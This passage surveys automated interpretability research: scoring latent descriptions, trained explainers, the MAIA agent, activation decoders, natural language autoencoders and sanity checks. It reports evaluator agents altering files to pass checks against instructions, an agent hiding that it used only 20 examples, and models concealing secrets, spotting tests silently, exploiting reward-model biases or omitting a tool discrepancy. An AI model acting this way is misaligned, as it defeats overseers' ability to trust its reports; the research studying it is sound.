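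The researchers scored each description with two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first group activated it more on average. In the output test, the researchers amplified the latent and two random latents, one at a time, while the model being studied generated text. A judge then tried to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

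Descriptions based on activating text generally did better on the input test, while those based on effects did better on the output test. Combining all three kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests, and for Gemma-2 it improved the scores by 6 to 10 percentage points over the best single method.

Combining descriptions of a latent's input and its effect can help explain it. One latent was active in text about business and competition and promoted words about war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" that neither description would have identified alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared activating-text and VocabProj descriptions for 100 latents. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of latents and covered complementary aspects for 23%. For another 23%, the effect was a more general version of the input pattern, and for the remaining 13% the descriptions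 had no clear relation.

Descriptions of effects can also help find inputs for latents that seem never to activate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used words and sentences suggested by the two methods to activate 62% of such latents in one type of SAE and 9.1% in another. Most of these responded to a prompt of only the marker that opens a text and one other token. This shows that the latents can activate, but not that they do so in ordinary text.

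### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues' intervention score tests a description of a latent's effect. They generate text twice from the same prompt, once normally and once with the latent amplified, and ask how much more probable the description becomes to a scorer that has read the amplified version:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid x_{\text{amplified}}) - \log p(z \mid x_{\text{normal}})\right]$$

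Here $z$ is the description and $x$ is the generated text. If the amplified text raises the description's probability from 1% to 5%, the pair contributes log 5, or about 1.6.

A large enough intervention can make almost any model repeat a few words, which would be easy to describe. The researchers therefore compared latents at the same intervention strength, measured by the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the intervention. They also scored random descriptions and latents from an untrained SAE, and both did worse than the real descriptions and the trained SAE's latents. The score doesn't test whether the description says when the latent is normally active.

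In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation, so latents with poor descriptions of their inputs tended to have somewhat better descriptions of their effects. One such latent promoted words about reputation but had no simple input pattern. A low fuzzing score is therefore a reason to try describing a latent's effect before deciding that it has no clear meaning, though the correlation is too weak to predict whether this will work for a particular latent. The correlation almost disappeared in the early layers, where intervention scores were generally low.

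### Explainers trained for the task

The first explainers were general-purpose models with a suitable prompt. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a specialised explainer trained at the research organisation Transluce. The researchers first had an ordinary model write many descriptions of each neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score. For one neuron, the descriptions and their scores included technical terms (0.04), words about stability or quality (0.08) and fragments containing "ab", as in "stab" and "LAB" (0.86). Most of the descriptions were plausible, but only one predicted the activations well.

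Running a large simulator on every candidate description would have been too slow, so Choi and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict activations directly. They then trained an explainer on the highest-scoring descriptions. With about 50 candidates per neuron, it matched the score that the untrained version would have reached with 150.

They used the trained explainer to describe all 458,752 neurons in one type of layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, choosing the best of 25 guesses for both the positive and the negative activations of each neuron. This cost about $0.046 per neuron. On 100 neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert who could revise them to improve the score.

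The simulator might have favoured descriptions like those it was trained on, so Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with an ordinary model as the simulator. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, but the automated descriptions still scored higher. Both comparisons mostly used the neurons' strongest examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues later found that descriptions from this pipeline did very well on their input test but did worse than effect-based descriptions on their output test.

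Later explainers receive the latent's direction, inserted among their own activations, instead of example texts. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to describe latents of Llama-3.1-8B this way, using existing descriptions from the public database Neuronpedia. For latents left out of training, a judge model rated how similar the new descriptions were to the existing ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own latents, and Qwen3-8B scored 70. Copying the description of the most similar training latent scored 58.5. Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, did as well as Llama-3.1-8B, so an explainer with similar internal representations seems to be enough.

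An explainer trained only to imitate existing descriptions may copy their mistakes. *SAEExplainer* adds training on real activations. The explainer writes several descriptions of a latent, another model writes texts to match each one, and the program measures how strongly those texts activate the latent. It then trains the explainer to prefer a description whose texts activate the latent strongly over one that sounds plausible but whose texts activate it less.

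For latents in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, texts based on the trained explainer's descriptions succeeded 46.1% of the time, compared with 40.0% for descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 38.9% for GPT-5. On the output test, the explainer scored 71.0% and the other two models both scored 63.3%. This is more independent evidence of improvement, because the first test is close to what the explainer was trained to do. However, the reward depends only on the strongest activation among the texts, so if a latent responds to both "don't stop" and "won't stop", a description that covers only the first could earn full marks.

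### How much the settings move the scores

Researchers often use these scores to compare SAE designs, which works only if the same latents get similar scores when the settings change. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this on two language models. They changed the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explainer or the wording of the description, and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means all of it, and values near or below 0 mean essentially none. These are the results for Apertus-8B:

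| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Detection scores were the most stable overall, while fuzzing scores changed a lot even when the description was only reworded. This is a problem for Paulo and colleagues' recommendation to rely on fuzzing, even though fuzzing agrees well with human raters. No score was stable when the researchers drew new examples. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as expected by chance. An investigator who wants to select individual latents should therefore score them on several draws.

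Average scores varied less, but still too much for comparisons between papers. On the other model, Pythia-160M, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the text collection. SAE design accounted for less than 7% of the variation in simulation scores, compared with 59% for the random draw. Averaging over many latents would remove some of that random variation, so these percentages alone don't rule out useful comparisons of SAEs. But which design came out better also depended on which score was used, and averaging over more latents wouldn't change that.

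Scores also depend on the share of test excerpts that activate the unit. Lasy and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A scorer that labels every excerpt active gets an F1 of 0.67 if half the excerpts activate the unit, but only 0.26 if 15% do. Their average of 0.49 came from a test with 15%, so it is better than a comparison with 0.67 on a balanced test would suggest. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that a scorer may do well without reading the description.

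### Revising descriptions and finding the fault

Bills and colleagues found that scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Newer pipelines repeat this revision many times. *SAGE* (2025) tests several competing descriptions of a latent and refines them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) generates 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 closely matched ones that shouldn't, then ranks the descriptions on seven measures. If two descriptions with different meanings do about equally well, it labels the latent polysemantic and reports both. The pipeline in *From Input to Output* revises three linked descriptions of what activates the latent, what the latent promotes, and how the two are related.

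Revising a description further won't help if the latent has no coherent pattern. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for telling whether a low score is due to the SAE or the explainer. It compares descriptions from three explainers on three scores. A person then looks at the activating examples for a small set of latents and assigns each latent to a category, and a classifier extends those judgements to the rest. If the examples have nothing in common, or two latents split one concept arbitrarily, the problem is in the SAE, which may need retraining. If the examples share a word ending or a topic that the descriptions leave out, the explainer needs a better prompt.

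Three experts used the system on 16,384 latents. Kim and colleagues treat agreement between explainers as a sign that a description is reliable, but acknowledge that the explainers may share biases. This is one reason they also use several scores and keep a person in the process.

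## Using AI agents and trained decoders to investigate a model

The basic description pipeline collects examples, describes them and scores the description in a fixed order. An AI agent, a language model that can run programs and use the results to choose its next step, can design a new experiment for each unit. If a channel is active on photographs of dogs on grass, the agent can generate images of a dog indoors and an empty lawn, compare the channel's activations and decide what to test next.

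### Running experiments on image neurons

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built an agent called MAIA to do this. MAIA consists of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and a set of functions that GPT-4V can combine in Python programs. These functions can:

- run images through a chosen neuron and return its activations, with the most active regions highlighted
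- find the 15 photographs in a large collection that activate the neuron most
- generate images from written prompts
- edit an image according to an instruction
- ask a new copy of GPT-4V what some images show or have in common
- save results for later experiments

The new copy of GPT-4V has no record of the earlier experiments, which is meant to limit confirmation bias.

An investigation might go like this (the neuron and the numbers are invented):

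1. MAIA finds the strongest photographs. Most show men in bow ties at formal events, with activations of about 9. The neuron could be responding to bow ties, formal clothes or men.
2. MAIA generates a man in a dinner jacket and an ordinary tie, a child in a bow tie and a dog in a bow tie. The activations are 1, 8 and 8, so bow ties are the best explanation so far.
3. It edits the picture of the dog, replacing the bow tie with a plain collar. The activation falls to 0.5.
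4. It checks whether other bows work too, by generating a gift with a ribbon and a girl with a bow in her hair. The activations are 7 and 8, so "bow ties" is too narrow.
5. It tries shoelaces and knotted rope, which barely activate the neuron, and returns the label "decorative bows".

The 15 photographs that activated the unit most strongly would have supported the label "bow ties" on their own. MAIA did worse when Rott Shaham and colleagues let it use only real photographs or only generated images. A better image generator improved its descriptions, so MAIA's tools may have limited it more than its reasoning did.

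Nobody knows the right description of a real neuron, so the researchers also built 85 artificial ones. Each was a program that looked for a concept in an image and returned its confidence as the activation. Some detected a single concept, such as stripes. Others detected either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, or detected one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human experts described a quarter of the neurons using the same tools as MAIA. Crowdworkers then saw the true label and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched it better:

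| Comparison | How often crowdworkers preferred the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA or MILAN | 73% |
| Human experts or MILAN | 83% |
| MAIA or human experts | 53% |

MILAN, the earlier labelling method, doesn't run experiments. MAIA's near-tie with the experts is encouraging, but it is based on only about 21 neurons. The artificial neurons were also limited to simple concepts that existing software could detect, so they were probably easier to describe than many real ones.

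The researchers took 100 real neurons from each of three image models and tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' activations on new images. MAIA's descriptions did better than MILAN's on all three models and often about as well as the experts'.

MAIA could also help remove a shortcut that a network had learned. The researchers trained a network to recognise four dog breeds, each of which usually appeared against the same kind of background, then tested it on images with different pairings. MAIA examined 50 neurons and kept 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of the background. A classifier that used only those neurons was 83.7% accurate, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 75.7% for a classifier that used 22 neurons selected by a standard statistical method. The statistical method reached 86.5% when it had balanced training examples, which MAIA did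 not have.

Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed supervision, because it sometimes favoured its existing hypothesis or drew conclusions from too few images. Its image editor also ignored some instructions, which could make an experiment misleading. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's design and can reuse results from earlier programs more freely. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA that must reach a conclusion after 25 rounds.

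### Decoders that answer questions

Instead of inferring what an activation represents from many experiments, researchers can train a language model to take the activation as input and describe it in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders to answer questions. The decoder starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains some placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" At an early layer, a program adds the target's activation $v$ to the decoder's own activation $h$ at each placeholder:

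$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This scales $v$ to the same length as $h$, so activations from different layers have a comparable influence.

The training data had about a million examples with known answers. The decoder learned to answer questions about instructions the target had received, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that produced the activations.

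Karvonen and colleagues then tested the decoders on models trained to conceal information. In one test, each model gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The decoder identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, the model followed a coded instruction without revealing it, and the decoder was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

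A decoder's correct answer may not reveal anything about the target's processing, because the decoder could reconstruct the input text from the activation (text inversion) and answer the question from that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that activations contain enough information to recover the prompt, and that decoders could pass some existing tests using only the input text.

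To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained target models on facts about 100 fictional people. They then gave each model only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the decoder about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. Decoders for the three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and the decoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The decoders therefore got some information from the activations that wasn't in the text, but not much of what the targets had learned, since the target models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly when asked directly.

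The decoders also tended to answer even when they had little information, because they had not been trained to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes training on better conversations and using activations from several layers at once, but still describes text inversion as an obstacle to evaluation.

### Limiting what the decoder can read

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) made the decoder's evidence easier to inspect. An encoder, much like a sparse autoencoder, reduces the activation at each token to 16 active concepts from a list of 32,768. The decoder receives only those concepts and the question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many different questions.

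The encoder and decoder first learn together from ordinary web text. The target model reads the beginning and middle of a passage, the encoder compresses the activations from the middle, and the decoder predicts the end. Training minimises

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(s_t \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}, E(a))$$

where $s_t$ is the next token of the ending and $E(a)$ is the compressed version of the activations. The researchers then fixed the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the target had assumed about its user.

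In one test, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for prime numbers it could not name unaided, such as the 9,950th, and included each answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it usually invented a mathematical trick, while the decoders often revealed the shortcut. But the prompt contained the shortcut, so text inversion could explain this result. A test with injected concepts avoids this problem because the text gives no clue to the concept. The researchers gave the model the message "Hi." and added a direction for a concept, such as oceans, to its activations. The decoder named the concept much more often than the model did.

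They also checked the decoder's surprising answers against the active concepts. When the target refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. This is weak support, because the description also covered full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many harmless prompts too.

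A second case has better support. The target often compares decimals incorrectly, for example answering that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked which non-numerical concepts the target was considering during such comparisons, the decoder mentioned dates or times about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had corrected such errors by suppressing neurons related to dates. That evidence comes from an intervention and does not depend on the decoder.

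Limiting the decoder to 16 concepts can also hide information. For one type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training), removing the limit more than tripled how often the decoder recognised what the model was about to do.

### Descriptions without a question

A question can suggest its own answer. A decoder asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian may simply guess yes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training a decoder to describe activations without being asked anything specific. Their system has two parts, both copied from the target model. A verbaliser turns one activation into a description, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow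 accurate reconstruction, measured by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the reconstructed activation and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The researchers' autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

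This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. To encourage readable text, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by another model. They also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its initial behaviour.

The descriptions helped researchers explain why an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

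The descriptions also suggested that the model recognised tests without saying so. The researchers read descriptions at 50 random positions in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never wrote that it was being tested. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations. Making prompts more realistic tended to reduce the number of flagged transcripts, and adding a direction for evaluation awareness increased it. The measure is useful for comparing conditions, but it doesn't give the probability that the model recognises a test.

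### Checking for invention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first checked whether the descriptions contained a hidden code that only the reconstructor could read. They found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French barely reduced the FVE.

Next, they checked claims about the input against the input itself. A substantial share were false, and further training did not reduce it. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

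The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's output would change. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" as a coming rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, changing "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers made the model choose odd numbers more often. These edits show that the reconstructor's directions affect the model roughly as the words suggest. They are weaker evidence that the original description was true, since adding a strong "mouse" direction might change the rhyme even if the model had not planned to use "rabbit".

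*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects to using reconstruction as a test of truth. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. If the verbaliser always wrote "Japanese history" for Korean history and "Korean history" for Japanese history, the reconstructor could learn the swap and rebuild every activation perfectly. Translating the descriptions into French wouldn't expose the error, but editing them might, because the model's output would then change in the wrong direction.

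Later work has tried to improve both the training and the tests. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, train the verbaliser to convey the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of a single one. This slowed the growth of false claims in three families of models. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately instead of treating good reconstruction as evidence for the whole description. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a model a broken tool, keeps the cases where the model invents a result, and checks whether the descriptions indicate that the result is fake. Scores varied so much between training runs that the paper doesn't use the test to compare autoencoders.

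### How well agents find a feature

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested how well agents can do a common interpretability task. The agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text, and has to find the SAE latent in Gemma-2-9B-IT that represents it best, out of 131,072. It writes its own test texts, sees which latents they activate, and submits one. There are 20 concepts, each with a reference latent chosen by experts. Each submission gets three scores:

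$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2r_{\text{expert}}}{r_{\text{agent}} + r_{\text{expert}}}$$

$$\text{Activation} = 100 \times \max(0,\ 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$$

$$\text{Steering} = 100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{T_{\text{latent}} - T_{\text{control}}}{4}\right)$$

In the first formula, $r$ is a latent's average position when all the latents are ranked by their activation on texts that express the concept. If the expert's latent averages 2nd and the agent's averages 6th, the score is 50. The second formula measures how well the latent separates those texts from others, including near misses such as English text about Portuguese. In the third, a judge model rates how strongly the model's output expresses the concept, from 0 to 4. $T_{\text{latent}}$ is the average rating when the latent is amplified, and $T_{\text{control}}$ is the higher of two average ratings, one with no intervention and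 one with a random direction.

Tan and colleagues tested ten agents, including these:

| Agent | Rank | Activation | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's latent | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The best agents nearly matched the experts at finding latents that respond selectively to a concept, but the ones they chose had only about half as much effect on the output as the experts' choices. The rank score partly measures whether the agent picked the same latent as the experts, because the experts' latent scores 100 by definition.

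Good agents designed tests that could prove them wrong. Claude Opus 5 was looking for a latent that represents cats and found one with an activation of 32.9 on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer", which produced an activation of 44.0, and "Catalytic converter", which produced 24.5. It concluded that the latent detected the letters "cat", rejected it and found the experts' latent.

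The same agent failed to act on its own evidence when looking for a latent that responds to Portuguese. It compared a Portuguese sentence with its Spanish and English translations, but submitted a latent that was more active on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81). Running more tests did not always lead to a better result. Kimi K3 had the highest average score with about 39 test texts and 32 candidate latents per task, while Claude Opus 5 used about 78 texts and 80 candidates. Agents based on generally more capable models tended to score higher.

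### Checking an agent's research

An agent that misreads its own results may still write a convincing report. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, therefore built MechEvalAgent, which checks the code and data behind interpretability research as well as the text. It makes three checks:

1. **Coherence.** Do the results support the conclusions, and does the code do what the plan describes?
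2. **Reproducibility.** Does the code run, and does an independent attempt get the same results? The agent repeating the work can't read the original report, so it can't copy the expected answer. Another agent compares the two sets of results.
3. **Generalisability.** Does the finding hold for another model or new data, and does the method work on a related task?

Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects: ten in which agents repeated published work, ten in which agents investigated open questions, and ten by human researchers. In one project, an agent tried to reproduce the circuit for indirect object identification. It concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another agent evaluated its circuit on only the first 20 examples and didn't disclose this. Its correlation was 0.66, while MechEvalAgent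 got 0.72 on the full dataset.

MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 problems the experts identified, plus 51 they missed. Versions that couldn't run the code agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time. The comparison is limited because only one expert reviewed each project, and the three experts also co-wrote the paper. MechEvalAgent ran each evaluation three times and marked an item as failed if it failed in any run, which would tend to increase the number of problems it reported.

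The evaluator also made mistakes. In early runs, it sometimes changed a project's files to justify a pass, against its instructions. The researchers restricted its access to the files, but it still occasionally altered code it was supposed to copy exactly. Its checks of generalisability could also be shallow, for example testing only whether early layers had a similar role in another model.

### Explaining one opaque model with another

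All these methods use one model to explain another, and nobody fully understands either model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their verbaliser could make its own inferences and describe something that isn't in the activation. They also can't tell which part of an activation led to a particular statement. A linear probing classifier has much less capacity to make such inferences, because it only computes a weighted sum.

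One reply is that a tool can be useful before anyone understands it, as long as its results can be checked independently. MAIA may choose its experiments badly, but the activations it measures come from the neuron itself. This reply is less convincing when another language model does the checking, as in several of these studies, because the two models may make the same mistakes. Predictive concept decoders partly address this by letting a person inspect the few concepts behind each statement, but a language model wrote the descriptions of those concepts.

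Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using descriptions to generate hypotheses, then testing those by other means. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a tool to solve a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Such checks aren't available for every claim, and some of the simpler methods, such as SAEs and linear classifiers, may miss information stored in nonlinear form.

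Another case shows how hard it can be to tell where a description comes from. The researchers audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that developers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned from fabricated documents that reward models prefer this. Auditing agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover this motive without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the audited model, so its parameters held the information from those documents, and it may have recalled some of that information instead of reading it from the activations. Either way, the information can help an auditor find out what the model has learned, but it is evidence about a particular answer only if it came from the activations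 that produced that answer.

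## Checking that a score measures what it should

Researchers use scores to choose between descriptions, latents and whole SAE designs. This only works if a wrong description would score lower. Researchers have developed several checks for this, and some have revealed high scores that depended little on the description.

### Scoring without the description

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) measured how well a simple rule could do on the usual tests without seeing the description. This resembles the control tasks used for probing classifiers.

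Most of the data came from fuzzing tests, which ask whether marked tokens fit a description. Neuronpedia had stored them for an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. Each test had 20 excerpts that activated the latent and five that didn't. The program that built the tests used a different rule for marking each kind:

- **Activating excerpts:** it marked every token whose activation was at least 30% of the excerpt's highest.
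- **Non-activating excerpts:** it marked a fixed number of tokens. This number was the average count of active tokens in the activating excerpts, rounded up, and any activation above zero counted as active.

Suppose each activating excerpt has activations of 10, 2 and 1 on three tokens and zero on the rest. Only the 10 passes the 30% threshold, so each activating excerpt gets one mark. But three tokens were active, so each non-activating excerpt gets three marks. In the real tests, activating excerpts had 1.9 marks on average and non-activating excerpts had 3.6.

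A rule can therefore answer "no" whenever an excerpt has the number of marks that the program gives non-activating excerpts, and "yes" otherwise. Chen scored this rule by its balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of activating excerpts accepted} + \text{share of the others rejected}\right)$$

A scorer that always answered "yes" would be right on 80% of the excerpts, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. Across 1,001 stored runs on 500 randomly chosen latents, the counting rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models that had read the descriptions averaged 0.838.

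The counting rule has an unfair advantage because Chen supplied the number of marks in the non-activating excerpts. A second rule used only the marks, answering "yes" if an excerpt had fewer than the most heavily marked excerpt in the same test. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data, so the fair test was on 500 new latents, where the rule scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On a small set of runs from another model, Gemma-2-2B, the difference was too uncertain to show which was better.

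Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. Running the scoring program again reproduced the stored order of the excerpts in all 2,030 runs, which is good evidence that the reconstruction is right.

Other tests give the answer away in other ways. The first two rows of this table show balanced accuracy and the last two show the correlation used in simulation scoring:

| Test | What the rule uses | Rule | Language model |
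|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, Gemma-2-2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Simulation, GPT-2 small | The strongest activation is usually on the middle token | 0.720 | 0.386 |
| Simulation, OpenAI's neurons | The five strongest excerpts come first in the file | 0.227 | 0.160 |

GPT-4, the simulator in the last row, wasn't given the order of the file, so it couldn't have used it. The language models in the fuzzing tests don't seem to have been counting marks either. When Chen gave the non-activating excerpts the same patterns of marks as the activating ones, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but Llama-3.1-70B's changed by only 0.001. Some evidence suggests that Gemini 2.0 Flash used position. It accepted activating excerpts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, although those excerpts may also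 have been harder to judge.

These results undermine absolute scores, since a balanced accuracy of 0.84 is not good evidence for a description if a rule that ignores the description can do better. They don't show that published rankings of latents or SAEs are wrong. Removing the clues in the marks changed the gap between two SAEs by only 0.004, and a test that Chen had planned in advance did not show that the position clue reordered latents. That test may not be sensitive enough to detect a reordering. It also showed no harm when Chen planted a position clue on purpose, though the planted clue had barely changed the ranking.

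An investigator can avoid most of these problems by cutting excerpts at random positions, marking both kinds of excerpt the same way, and reporting the score of the best simple rule next to the scorer's.

### Shuffling the descriptions

Another check is to keep the test the same but give the scorer a description of a different latent. If the score barely changes, the scorer was not relying on the description.

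For this check, Chen built new excerpts from ordinary web text, each 64 tokens long, with the strongest activation at a random position. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, rated on a ten-level scale how well each token fitted the description. Over 49 latents, the correlation between Jev's ratings and the true activations averaged 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Always predicting the middle token scored 0.003, so a good score on these excerpts depended on the description.

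Some of that score could still come from recognising which excerpts activate the latent, without finding the right token. Chen separated the two parts and found that 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from differences between tokens in the same excerpt.

Even with a shuffling test, a score still needs to be compared with the scores of simple rules. On Neuronpedia's original excerpts, shuffling the descriptions lowered Jev's score by about 94%, so Jev was evidently using the descriptions. But with the right descriptions it scored 0.478, while always predicting the middle token scored 0.720.

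A scorer trained on such excerpts can learn the clues directly. Chen trained a small model on the excerpts without any descriptions, and it scored 83% as high as the same model trained with descriptions. This is a reason to test trained simulators on excerpts from a different source than their training data.

### Randomising the network

A latent may reflect nothing the network learned, even if its description is correct and the scorer uses that description properly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested for this in much the same way that Adebayo and colleagues had tested relevance maps. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on both the original and randomized models, and scored descriptions of 100 latents from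 each SAE.

Fuzzing scores were similar for the trained and random networks in the larger models, but in the smallest, with 70 million parameters, the random network scored noticeably lower. As a control, the researchers ran a trained network but replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. Scores were then close to chance, so the method doesn't give high scores to everything.

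The likely reason is that a random network still responds consistently to its input. It gives "stop" a different activation from "go", and an SAE can turn that difference into a latent for "stop". The description "the word 'stop'" would then be accurate and score well, even though the network had learned nothing.

To look for this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens:

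$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$. A latent that is active only on "stop" has an $H$ of 0, and one that is equally active on four tokens has an $H$ of 2. In the trained networks, $H$ rose in later layers, as it should if those layers represent more abstract features. In the random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. But $H$ can't replace the score, because it was also high in the control with random noise.

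Heap and colleagues argue that an average score can hide the difference between what SAEs find in a trained network and in a random one, so a study should also report the score for a randomised copy. They don't conclude that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. They tested only one family of models, and they cite earlier work in which SAEs recovered much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

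### Randomising the directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. One version started each latent's decoder direction at random and kept it close to that starting point during training. Another froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and a third did the same with the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each latent is active. The rest of each SAE trained normally.

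For one SAE design, the descriptions of fully trained latents allowed a scorer to tell activating from non-activating texts with 90% accuracy. For latents whose directions had stayed close to random, accuracy was 88%. The version with a fixed encoder did much worse on this test, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 70%. The same SAEs also had similar results on some other common tests:

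| SAE | Variance explained | Recognising a concept from one latent | Editing one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The last column measures whether changing the latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

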